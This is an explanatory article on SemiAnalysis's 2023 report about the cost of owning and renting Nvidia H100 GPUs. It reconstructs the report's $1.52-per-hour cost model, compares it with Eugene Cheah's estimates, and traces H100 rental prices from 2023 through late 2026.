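# SemiAnalysis's 2023 report on GPU cloud economics and the price of renting an H100

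## What did the report argue, and what was it responding to?

Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* on 4 December 2023. They argued that a company that rents out AI chips spends most of its money on buying the chips and paying interest on the purchase, so almost anyone able to raise the money could enter the business. By their estimate, even a rather badly run company could own and run an H100, Nvidia's main data-centre AI chip of that year, for about $1.53 an hour. Customers were paying from about $2 to more than $3 an hour to rent one. Rental prices fell from then until October 2025 and have since risen sharply.

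### H100 servers and the companies that rent them out

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once, and AI companies use GPUs to train models and to run them for users. H100s mostly come eight to a server. Nvidia connects the eight through four switch chips, so each can exchange data directly with any other. Nvidia's own version of the server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory and draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. Clay Pascal's market survey *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), which drew on talks with cloud executives and founders, put the price of an eight-GPU server from makers such as Supermicro at $300,000 to $380,000 that August.

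Startups seldom bought such machines. According to Pascal, they rented them, and the specialist GPU clouds rented most of their large blocks to young companies that were building language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) from scratch. These companies signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. The industry quotes prices per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting a thousand H100s around the clock for three years cost about $53 million.

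Two kinds of company rent out GPUs. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell many other products too. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, do little except rent out GPUs, and often keep their servers in colocation, renting space, power and cooling in somebody else's data centre. (Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) date the word "neocloud" to October 2024, after the report; in 2023 Patel and Nishball wrote of "pureplay GPU clouds".) Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, noted that hyperscalers raise money most cheaply because of their many other businesses, yet charge the most because they have captive corporate customers and are used to high margins. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, found that large enterprises rented mainly from hyperscalers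 and CoreWeave, and rarely from the smaller newcomers, largely because of security concerns.

A customer can rent GPUs on demand, by the hour and without commitment, usually at a posted price, or sign a term contract that fixes a negotiated price for months or years. CoreWeave's term contracts typically run two to five years, and customers must pay whether or not they use the chips. These contracts accounted for 96% of the company's 2024 revenue, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*. Customers who commit get a large discount. In late 2023, Amazon charged about $98 an hour for eight H100s on demand ($12.25 per GPU) and $43 with a three-year commitment ($5.38 per GPU), according to DeepLearning.AI's *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*.

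Providers of on-demand GPUs keep posted prices fixed for long periods and watch utilisation, the share of available GPU-hours that customers pay for. They cut prices when too many GPUs are idle and raise them when none are left. Most of the money, however, is spent under term contracts, and the parties seldom publish what they agreed. SemiAnalysis observed in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that posted prices often move only after contract prices do, so public price lists cover only part of the market and often reflect changes late.

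### The rush of 2023

In the summer of 2023, Microsoft and Google were effectively sold out of H100s for companies that wanted hundreds or thousands of them, and Amazon was close to selling out. Pascal estimated that the main buyers wanted about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion, but warned that the total counted some demand twice and might be far too high. Companies added to the demand by reserving GPUs they did not yet need, for fear that they could not get them later.

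Nvidia gave each cloud an allocation instead of simply selling to the highest bidder. It asked who the final customer would be and preferred famous names and promising startups. Pascal also suspected, without firm evidence, that Nvidia favoured clouds that were not designing their own chips. CoreWeave benefited from this system. Nvidia had invested in it, and The Stack's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on big cloud* describes how their partnership secured the startup scarce GPUs just as the cryptocurrency boom faded. CoreWeave was the first cloud to offer H100s, and Pascal estimated that it had booked 35,000 to 40,000 of them, compared with roughly 25,000 for Google.

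Lenders and investors then put money into GPU clouds. In August 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from a group led by Magnetar Capital and Blackstone, using H100s as collateral. Reuters called the arrangement unusual in *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips*. By December investors valued the company at $7 billion, according to VentureBeat's *Feeding the hunger for Nvidia GPU access is big business*. That was about thirty times its 2023 revenue of $229 million, as reported in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. Lambda had raised $44 million in March, partly to install H100s, and raised another $320 million early in 2024. Newcomers also entered the market, including Voltage Park, a nonprofit funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb. It planned to offer 24,000 H100s, worth roughly $500 million, at prices from $1.89 an hour.

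Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis had seen proposals from more than a dozen firms to raise equity or debt to start GPU clouds, and they assumed there were many more they had not seen. By December, fewer proposals were arriving, and they set out to explain why so many people had had the same idea at once.

### Why capital seemed to be the only barrier

Their explanation starts with software. A general cloud such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells databases, storage, connections to other companies' services, and guarantees that customers who share a machine cannot reach each other's data. Patel and Nishball argued that a GPU cloud could leave all this out, and that in many cases it did not even need virtualisation, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Their example was Titan, which they described as Amazon's best model. AWS engineers trained it with Nvidia's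 NeMo framework, even though AWS sells SageMaker, its own platform for building, training and deploying AI models.

According to Nvidia's own account of the episode, the AWS team used NeMo for some of the largest Titan models, and one of the team's scientists, Leonard Lausen, praised NeMo for keeping the GPUs busy and for working on larger clusters. But the team also used AWS's own networking to connect the GPUs, and it devised a way to stream training data from AWS's storage service. Amazon therefore did without its own training platform but still relied on other AWS technology. Patel and Nishball conceded that NeMo and SageMaker are not exactly comparable. This customer may also have been atypical, since engineers who can adapt NeMo to a new model need much less help from a cloud provider than a bank or a retailer would.

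The hardware is also simpler to offer. Customers of a general cloud want many different combinations of processor, memory, storage and networking, and a provider has to be able to rearrange them. GPU customers in 2023 wanted H100s for nearly everything and committed to servers for long periods, so the main decision left was how many. Networking and storage cost little compared with the GPUs, so a provider could overspend on networking or buy ready-made fast storage from suppliers such as Weka and Vast without much harm. Moving data was also cheap, so where it was already stored mattered little except to the biggest users.

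Pascal's interviews largely support this for training, where startups kept asking for H100s with InfiniBand, a fast type of network. They support it less well for running finished models. One cloud executive thought much cheaper Nvidia chips were more than enough for that, but another replied that the newest open models needed more than those chips could provide.

Patel and Nishball based their case mainly on a comparison of the monthly total cost of ownership (TCO) of an ordinary server and an H100 server, both in colocation. TCO is everything it costs to own and run a machine over its life, and it has two parts. Capital cost is the purchase price repaid with interest, and hosting cost covers space, power, cooling and upkeep. The ordinary server came to $301 a month in capital and $220 in hosting, and the H100 server came to $7,025 and $1,871. Hosting was therefore 42% of the total for the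 ordinary server and 21% for the H100 server. Patel and Nishball attributed this difference to Nvidia's very high profit margins, which raise the purchase price but not the electricity bill. Pascal's estimate for a GPU cluster was lower still, at 10–15% for power and hosting together.

This takes away much of the hyperscalers' usual advantage in designing and running data centres well. The standard measure of a data centre's energy efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy it draws divided by the energy that reaches its computers, with 1 as the ideal. Patel and Nishball placed Google, Amazon and Microsoft close to 1, most colocation sites at about 1.4 or worse, and the newest sites for GPU clouds at around 1.25. At 1.4, a provider pays for 40% more electricity than its computers use. If, for illustration, a hyperscaler could host any server for a third less than a neocloud,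 it would save 14% of the total cost of the ordinary server but only 7% of the total cost of the H100 server. A neocloud could make up the 7% by accepting a thinner margin.

Capital was therefore "the only real barrier to entry", and plenty of people had it. But if capital is the main cost, the advantage goes to whoever can borrow most cheaply, and by Patel and Nishball's account in 2024 that is the hyperscalers. The high prices that hyperscalers chose to charge protected the neoclouds. Amazon charged $5.38 per GPU-hour with a three-year commitment, which left neoclouds plenty of room to charge less.

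Patel and Nishball mentioned one other advantage, a "cozy relationship with Nvidia", but only in a parenthesis. It mattered a great deal in 2023, because a would-be provider with cash but no allocation of GPUs had nothing to rent out. Still, cash helped secure an allocation. Pascal reported that buyers who committed to bigger orders and put more money down got larger allocations.

### Two prices and an eight-year chip

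Patel and Nishball called the returns from renting out H100s "tremendous". The best deals were around $2 an hour, and some "desperate" renters were paying more than $3. The owner's cost was $1.53 an hour, so the lower price left a profit of a little under 50 cents an hour, and the higher one was nearly double the cost.

Both prices were well below those posted at the time. CoreWeave's list prices started at $4.76, which suggests that negotiated contracts could be much cheaper. Voltage Park's $1.89 was lower than Patel and Nishball's best deal, but it was a starting price, and the company served only selected startups until January 2024, so it does little to contradict them.

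CoreWeave had been pitching an eight-year useful life for GPUs, a calculation that Patel and Nishball dismissed as "utter nonsense". An owner's accounts spread the purchase price of a GPU over the number of years it is expected to earn money. Assuming eight years instead of four halves the annual charge, which can turn a loss into a profit on paper at the same rental price. A lender who accepts the eight-year figure takes the risk that customers will stop paying for H100s well before the eight years are up, as Nvidia brings out faster chips.

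### What outsiders can check

Only the opening of the report is free to read, and the table behind the $1.53 figure appears there as an image. Patel and Nishball called the model a simplified framework and said many of its assumptions did not match real colocation. They reserved what they considered more realistic figures for paying subscribers. The $1.53 figure illustrates well how the costs divide, but it is weak evidence of what any provider was paying.

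The free opening also contains no dated forecast of rental prices. In March 2025, after prices had dropped, Patel and colleagues wrote that SemiAnalysis had predicted the market's cooling in the December 2023 report. They credited the report with the point that technical progress makes computing cheaper over time, but the opening does not make that point. A reader could still infer from the opening that prices would fall, because high returns and easy entry ought to draw in new supply, but Patel and Nishball did not draw that conclusion in the free text. Any prediction they made in the report would have been in the section for subscribers.

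SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in its reputation for such calls. It describes itself as an independent research firm with more than 318,000 newsletter subscribers, and it also sells data and consulting. Its *AI Cloud TCO Model*, a paid product that includes rental price forecasts, is intended for cloud operators, their investors and lenders, and companies that rent GPUs. The firm also sells rental price indices, helps AI labs find GPUs, and, by its own account in 2026, arranges a few of the rentals itself.

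## How does the model reach $1.525 an hour, and which assumptions matter most?

Patel and Nishball calculated their hourly figure from the monthly costs of an H100 server, which are $7,025 for capital and $1,871 for hosting. The total is $8,896, or $1,112 for each of the eight GPUs. An average month has 730 hours, so each GPU costs $1.52 an hour, of which $1.20 is capital and $0.32 is hosting. They printed $1.525, and the small difference probably comes from rounding.

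This calculation spreads the cost over every hour of the month, whether or not the GPUs are rented. An owner with idle GPUs therefore needs more than $1.52 for each hour sold to break even. The monthly cost is also fixed for the term of the loan, while rental prices can change.

### The purchase price behind the capital cost

Patel and Nishball gave the interest rate, 13%, but their free text contains neither the purchase price nor the repayment period. A reader can narrow these down. If the owner borrows the whole price and repays it in equal monthly instalments, as with a mortgage, then

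monthly payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the monthly interest rate (13% divided by 12, or about 1.083%) and n is the number of payments. A payment of $7,025 repays about $262,000 over four years or about $309,000 over five. Both prices are inferences.

The five-year figure of $309,000 fits reported prices better than $262,000 does. According to a caption to the cost table, the capital cost includes a share of the network that connects the servers, but $262,000 would not have covered even the server. Patel and Wong (2023), in *AI Server Cost Analysis*, put Nvidia's own H100 server at around $270,000. In October 2024, Patel and Nishball gave the same price for a standard server from other makers, and $318,000 per server for a 1,024-GPU cluster with the network but without storage. The five-year figure is close to that $318,000, but it is a favourable price for 2023, when Pascal's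 August survey found servers selling for $300,000 to $380,000.

Patel and Wong also estimated that Nvidia made a gross profit of almost $190,000 on each H100 server, which allows a rough test of the claim that Nvidia's margins explain why capital dominates. Without that profit, the $309,000 would fall to about $119,000, and hosting would make up 41% of the monthly cost instead of 21%. Hosting makes up 42% for the ordinary server, so Nvidia's profit is large enough to account for nearly all of the difference in hosting's share. The comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary server's price still includes its own suppliers' profits.

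A careful buyer can avoid some of the cost. In their 2024 guide, Patel and Nishball recommended a mid-range processor, half the usual memory and no Nvidia BlueField-3 cards (extra processors for network traffic), which together cut the price of a server from $270,000 to $256,400. Fewer switches and more copper cabling in place of expensive optical links helped cut the total with networking from $318,000 to $283,000. Over five years at 13%, that saves 14 cents per GPU-hour. They also advised against an Nvidia management package with a list price of $4,500 per GPU a year, or 51 cents per GPU-hour.

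### How much efficient hosting saves

Cutting hosting costs by 20% lowers the total cost of an H100 server by only 4%, compared with 8% for an ordinary server. Electricity is only part of the hosting cost. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) puts the electricity bill for a cluster of 20,480 H100s at $20.7 million a year, or about 12 cents per GPU-hour. Each GPU, with its share of the servers, network and storage, needs 1,389 watts of capacity and uses 80% of it on average. The estimate assumes a PUE of 1.25, the figure the 2023 report gave for the newest GPU sites, and the average American electricity price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

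With the same inputs, lowering the PUE from 1.4, typical of a colocation site, to a perfect 1 would save less than 4 cents per GPU-hour, about 2.4% of the $1.52. For an ordinary server drawing about a kilowatt, the saving would be closer to 4%. Most of the hyperscalers' hosting advantage must therefore come from other sources, such as the cheaper construction that Patel and Nishball also mentioned.

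The gap in PUE may also be smaller than the 2023 report suggested. The report described hyperscalers' PUE as approaching 1, but three months later Patel and colleagues wrote only that most hyperscale sites were below 1.4 and that some of Google's were claimed to be below 1.1. They put typical corporate colocation at 1.5 to 1.6 and wrote that most new AI data centres were aiming for less than 1.3, so a neocloud in a new building could be more efficient than a hyperscaler in an older one. They also called PUE "a very flawed metric" because it counts server fans, which are used for cooling, as computing equipment.

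The hosting figure may be too low. *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, by CloudRift, a vendor in this market, gives a market average of $170 to $200 a month per kilowatt of colocation capacity, or $1,734 to $2,040 for a 10.2-kilowatt server. Colocation fees alone could therefore take up the entire $1,871 hosting figure. CloudRift also allows 4% of the purchase cost each year for spare parts and support contracts, or about 14 cents per GPU-hour for an H100. If the owner had to pay for electricity, spares and support on top of colocation, hosting would cost about $0.58 per GPU-hour and the total would be about $1.78.

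A full calculation should also include storage, installation, internet connections and support engineers, which Patel and colleagues listed in March 2025 among the costs of a cluster.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the inferred purchase cost of $309,000, repaid over five years at 13% interest, with $1,871 a month for hosting. Each row changes only one of these figures.

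| Change | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $1.52 |
| Three years instead of five | $2.10 |
| Four years | $1.74 |
| Eight years | $1.21 |
| Interest of 7% instead of 13% | $1.37 |
| Purchase cost of $283,000 | $1.42 |
| Purchase cost of $380,000 | $1.80 |
| Hosting 20% cheaper | $1.46 |
| Hosting twice as expensive | $1.84 |

The number of years an H100 is assumed to earn money has the greatest effect. If it earned money for only three years, it would cost more per hour than the $2 that Patel and Nishball's best-placed customers were paying. Extending the period to eight years, as CoreWeave had proposed, lowers the hourly cost by 31 cents, almost as much as free hosting would. This explains why Patel and Nishball objected so strongly to the eight-year figure.

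The interest rate also matters, though less. An owner who borrows at 7% spends about 16 cents less per GPU-hour than one who borrows at 13%, roughly four times what a perfect PUE would save. This supports Patel and Nishball's view that capital costs are "the main knob".

The simple formula omits several factors that can raise or lower the result. SemiAnalysis now sells a much more detailed model that estimates resale value and lets users adjust the mix of debt and equity, customers' advance payments, repairs, tax and the GPUs' operating life. If an owner could sell a server after five years for a fifth of its purchase cost, the hourly cost would fall by about 13 cents. Advance payments reduce how much an owner has to borrow.

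Hardware prices have also changed. Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the price of an H100 server had fallen to about $190,000, or $250,000 with storage, networking and other items for a typical hyperscaler. They used a cost of $1.42 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.17 for a hyperscaler that owns its H100s, using pricing surveys from July 2026. The 2023 formula also produces $1.17 with inputs of $250,000, five years, 7% interest and the old hosting cost. The exact match is probably luck, but it suggests the formula still works tolerably well with newer prices.

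When server prices fall, later entrants can charge less and still cover their costs, but an owner who bought in 2023 is still repaying the old price.

### Idle GPUs and rents below cost

If every GPU is rented all the time, an owner who charges $2 an hour per GPU keeps 24% of revenue after paying for hosting and the loan, and one who charges $3 keeps 49%. For a server with eight GPUs, that is about $33,000 a year at $2 and $103,000 at $3. This simplified case assumes the loan covers the whole purchase price, so the owner earns these sums without investing any money. That helps explain why Patel and Nishball called the returns "tremendous".

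Idle time quickly reduces them. If customers pay for 80% of the available hours, each of those hours has to cover $1.91 of costs, which leaves 9 cents of profit at a rent of $2. The break-even utilisation is the hourly cost divided by the rent:

- at $3 an hour, 51%
- at $2 an hour, 76%
- at $1.70 an hour, 90%

The last of these rents is the low that one-year H100 contracts reached in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. At that price, an owner with 2023 costs would need to keep nearly all its GPUs rented to break even.

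Rents can fall well below $1.52 without driving GPUs off the market, because an owner who has bought a server owes the loan payments whether or not anyone rents it. Any rent above the $0.32 for hosting helps to cover those payments. At $1 an hour, for example, the owner loses 52 cents against the full cost, but would lose the whole $1.20 of capital cost by shutting the server down. The lowest rent worth accepting may be below $0.32 for an owner who has already committed to colocation space, since switching a server off then saves little more than the electricity, about 12 cents per GPU-hour.

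The $1.52 figure is therefore more useful for deciding whether to buy an H100 than for predicting how low rents can go. New buyers should not invest if they expect rents below their full cost, but owners who have already installed H100s have good reason to keep renting them out.

### Why Eugene Cheah's thresholds are higher

In *$2 H100s*, Cheah (2024) was much more pessimistic about buying H100s. Eugene Cheah co-founded Featherless.AI, a company that runs open AI models for customers and rents its GPUs rather than buying them. Cheah assumed that each GPU costs $50,000 before electricity and cooling and lasts five years, and that rents gradually fall by half in that time. On these assumptions, an owner who starts by charging less than $2.85 an hour does worse than the stock market, and one who starts below $1.65 loses money. Both thresholds hold only if customers rent every GPU all the time,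 which Cheah called unreasonable.

Cheah's $1.65 and Patel and Nishball's $1.52 measure different things, though the amounts are close. Patel and Nishball's figure is a steady rent that repays the purchase price with 13% interest and covers hosting. Cheah's is an opening rent that falls every year and roughly returns the original $50,000, without interest.

The purchase costs also differ. The $309,000 inferred from Patel and Nishball's model comes to about $39,000 per GPU, while Cheah uses $50,000. Hashrate Index, which covers cryptocurrency mining, also estimates roughly $50,000 per H100 for a newly built 1,000-GPU cluster, but that includes shared storage and the building. An owner in colocation pays for the building through the monthly hosting bill instead. Patel and Nishball's method gives about $1.67 an hour with Cheah's $50,000 and only electricity added for hosting. The higher purchase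 cost therefore explains only a small part of the gap between $1.52 and $2.85.

Falling rents explain more of it. If rents average 90% of their opening level in the first year, 80% in the second, and so on down to 50% in the fifth, the opening rent has to be about $2.31 an hour to cover $1.67 an hour with interest at 13%.

Most of the remaining gap appears to come from how Cheah calculated returns. Cheah reported a return of more than 20% a year for an opening rent of $4.50 and barely above 10% for $2.85. Adding up five years of rent and treating the total as a single payment at the end gives similar results, about 22% and 12%. But the rent arrives throughout the five years, and the owner can use the early payments to reduce debt or invest elsewhere. Counting each year's rent at the end of that year raises the return at $2.85 to about 25% before electricity. An opening rent of about $2.25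 would then return 10% a year, even after electricity costs. Elsewhere in the article, Cheah gave the same figure as the price below which a new cluster might be unprofitable, depending on running costs.

The spreadsheet also had a smaller error, which was that it didn't subtract electricity correctly in the cheaper scenarios. A reader pointed this out in the comments on Latent.Space, the newsletter that published the article. Cheah acknowledged the mistake, found that it changed the results less than feared, and mentioned feedback that 10% was a high benchmark.

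Cheah's threshold of $2.85 is therefore probably too high, but the assumption of falling rents exposes a weakness in the simple 2023 calculation. With Patel and Nishball's own costs and rents that fall by half, the opening rent needed to break even rises from $1.52 to about $2.10, which is more than the $2 they gave for the best deals. An owner who signed a customer for five years at $2 would keep 24% of the revenue, but one who started at $2 on demand and had to halve the price as the market fell would lose money even with every GPU rented.

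## What happened to H100 rental prices after December 2023?

The price of a one-year H100 contract fell from about $3 an hour in late 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Other measures moved by different amounts and sometimes at different times, so interpreting them requires knowing what each price covers.

### Why quoted prices differ

In July 2026, list prices for essentially the same H100 chip ranged from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at a hyperscaler, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Google listed eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 each.

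Committing to a long contract usually lowers the price, but it may not in a shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental because companies were paying extra to secure GPUs for later.

Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals, while the median counts 36 listings from 34 providers equally, regardless of provider size.

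SemiAnalysis publishes two measures of H100 rental prices. For its one-year contract index, it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and reports the 25th to 75th percentile range of their prices. Its hourly composite, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, combines the survey with prices from clouds and marketplaces and gives hyperscalers extra weight. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the contract price rose by 38% while the composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80, so the composite alone did not show that the market had turned.

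Several other firms now track H100 rents:

- Silicon Data, a startup, publishes a rental index. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, gives its readings as $3.06 in September 2024 and $2.36 in June 2025.
- Ornn's index uses actual rental deals. It peaked at $2.94 on 25 May 2026 and then fell back by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*.
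- S&P Global's Platts division, best known for pricing oil and gas, launched daily GPU prices on 1 December 2026, as 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reported. They cover the H100 and three newer Nvidia chips, both on demand and on cheaper terms that let the provider interrupt the service.

### How $2 and $8 could both be right in 2023

Against Patel and Nishball's $2 to $3, Cheah remembers rents in 2023 that started at about $4.70 and went past $8.

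SemiAnalysis's price history contains figures close to both accounts. For the second half of 2023, it lists $2.65 to $3.30 for one-year contracts and $6.62 for the composite. Patel and Nishball were evidently describing negotiated contracts, while Cheah was describing what startups paid when they needed GPUs quickly and had little bargaining power. The $2 deals fall below SemiAnalysis's middle range, as expected for the best deals on the market.

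The one remaining disagreement with SemiAnalysis is that Cheah also recalls providers pushing three- to five-year commitments at $4 or more, typically with half to all of the money upfront. SemiAnalysis's range leaves out the most expensive quarter of contracts, and Cheah's examples were startups paying to reach the front of the queue for a new cluster. That may fully explain the disagreement, but the contracts are private, so it can't be checked.

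### The price record

| Date | Type of price | Per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rents quoted to startups | $4.70 to over $8 | Cheah |
| Second half of 2023 | Composite, weighted towards hyperscalers | $6.62 | SemiAnalysis |
| Second half of 2023 | One-year contract, middle half | $2.65–3.30 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early 2024 | Typical rent at several providers | about $2.85 | Cheah |
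| August 2024 | Auctioned slices of days to weeks | $1–2 | Cheah |
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 | Crosley |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | One-year contract, middle half | $1.90–2.10 | SemiAnalysis |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.36 | Crosley |
| October 2025 | One-year contract, midpoint | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | On-demand range | $2.20–3.00 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract, midpoint | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
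| 25 May 2026 | Ornn index, peak | $2.94 | LeoDex |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised on-demand median | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
| Late November 2026 | Silicon Data index | $3.08 | Silicon Data |

Only rows of the same type are comparable. The drop from Cheah's $8 to $1, for instance, is from a desperate buyer's price to an auction price for leftover capacity.

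### The glut of 2024

Most of the fall in contract prices came by the end of 2024. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's one-year range dropped by a third, from $2.98 in the second half of 2023 to $2.00 in the last quarter of 2024, then by another 15% to its low in October 2025. The composite started from much higher posted prices and fell further, by 58% between late 2023 and July 2025.

On the supply side, Cheah points first to late deliveries. Many H100s ordered in 2023 arrived six months or more behind schedule, and by then some customers no longer needed the ones they had reserved. A startup might have signed a three-year contract at $3 or $4 an hour to train a language model from scratch. If it then finished training, or decided to adapt a free model such as Meta's Llama 3 instead, it still owed rent for the rest of the contract. Any income from subletting the GPUs reduced its loss, so it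 had a strong reason to undercut the regular providers. It could do so through resale companies such as Runpod, Together.ai and SF Compute, and those that sold by auction pushed prices down fastest.

Demand for mid-sized clusters shrank at the same time. Adapting an existing model (fine-tuning) usually takes one server and rarely more than four, while training even a fairly small one from scratch takes 16 or more. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still needed 16 H100 servers at once for training, and that there were more than 50 clusters of at least that size. Counting teams is a crude measure of demand, since one large lab can use more GPUs than dozens of startups. But the largest developers, including Meta and xAI, were building their own data centres, leaving the rental market to smaller customers.

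Those customers also had alternatives for running finished models. Nvidia's L40S had about a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price, or roughly 1.7 times as much computing per dollar. Chips from AMD and Intel were suitable too, though unproven for training on large clusters.

Cheah's explanation is persuasive, but the prices that made the article famous came from the cheapest part of the market. In the quarter when short rentals were selling for $1 to $2, SemiAnalysis recorded $3.45 for on-demand rental and $2.15 to $2.45 for one-year contracts. Cheah put the decline at 40% a year or more, especially for small clusters, but one-year contract prices had fallen by about 23% since the second half of 2023.

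### Why Blackwell did not bring a second collapse

By early 2025 the main threat to H100 rental prices was Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia combines with its own CPUs in large, tightly connected systems.

Patel and colleagues set out SemiAnalysis's way of forecasting rents in March 2025. A customer wants computing done and does not much care which chip does it, so an older chip has to offer the same cost per unit of work as a newer one:

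H100 rent = GB200 rent × (work an H100 does per hour ÷ work a GB200 does per hour)

In Patel and colleagues' example, a GB200 rents for $2.20 an hour, and an H100 must rent for $0.98 an hour to compete. These figures imply that a GB200 does about 2.24 times as much work per hour as an H100. They called the H100's price 65% lower, but $0.98 is 55% below $2.20, and a price 65% lower would be $0.77.

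They also reported that SemiAnalysis's price forecasts for the preceding year had been off by 2% to 3%. That would be impressive, because one-year contract prices fell by about 30% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, but outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

The one-year price of renting an H100 stayed at about $1.95 through the first half of 2025, fell to a low of $1.70, and was rising slightly by November. It never came near $0.98, although many people in the industry had expected rents to drop steeply as Blackwell systems came online.

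The formula works only if customers can rent the newer chip at the stated price, and most could not. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a post on the site of a lender in this market, explains that hyperscalers had reserved Nvidia's Blackwell output through mid-2026. Smaller buyers had to use older chips, and few new H100s were arriving.

Systems like the GB300 are best for serving large models to many users, but SemiAnalysis found that H100s could still offer the best value for training. AI labs renewed their H100 contracts, in some cases at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some renewals ran to 2028. As a result, those GPUs did not return to the market and push prices down.

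Blackwell rents then rose too, and by 28 November 2026 a B200 cost $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the ratio from March 2025 also held for the B200, an H100 would be competitive at up to $4.24, well above the price in Silicon Data's index. So the method was reasonable, but the example assumed plentiful Blackwell chips at $2.20.

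### The rise of 2026

The price of one-year H100 contracts passed $2 in late January 2026 and rose another 15% to 20% within a month. On-demand H100s were sold out from February. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), half the providers it asked had none. Some tenants were dividing their clusters and subletting the parts. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

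SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand mainly to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps and use far more computing than a chatbot. Its main evidence is that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, driven by its coding agent Claude Code. Demand also came from image and video generators, newly funded AI labs, and open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, which any company with enough GPUs can run.

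Supply also tightened because server memory was getting more expensive. Contract prices for the two main kinds were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters because the expected returns no longer justified them. Providers that already had GPUs could now ask for longer contracts and larger advance payments.

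As in 2023, on-demand customers held on to GPUs for fear of not getting them back, and providers hurried to order hardware before its price rose further, which pushed the price up. SemiAnalysis has a commercial stake in this market, but other firms' measures also rose. Silicon Data's index was $3.08 in late November 2026, 57% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $1.96 in November 2025. The November 2026 figure is almost exactly the same as the index's level in September 2024.

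These prices may be less representative of the whole market than they seem. For most of 2026, very few GPUs were rented on contracts shorter than three years, because AI labs and hyperscalers had reserved nearly all new capacity for up to five years. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on SemiAnalysis's data, describes short-term prices in that period as badly distorted by thin trading.

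Phillips (2026) noted in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies charge for, plunged in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Usage surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply. SemiAnalysis had argued in the spring that AI tools returned five to ten times their cost, which left plenty of room for rents to rise before customers cut back. The slowdown in spending is a reason to doubt that there is that much room.

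### The dispute of late November 2026

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told clients that it was "starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown" in Nvidia chips. Its first example was SpaceX, which rents GPUs to Anthropic, Google and others. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, against a market rate of $6.53. Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen by 24% since mid-October, and its H200 index by 16% since early November.

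The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply that tested the belief that demand was insatiable. In a companion piece, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, The Information drew on brokers and asked whether some AI developers had committed to more servers than they needed. This is much like the first stage of the glut that Cheah described in 2024.

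SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 had dropped by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts, but it attributed the drop to new supply rather than weakening demand. According to 华尔街见闻, the supply came from three sources. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies was adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts. New American export rules had forced out foreign tenants using about 300 megawatts, and the owners needed to find new ones. By SemiAnalysis's conversion, 600 megawatts is enough for roughly 290,000 GB300s.

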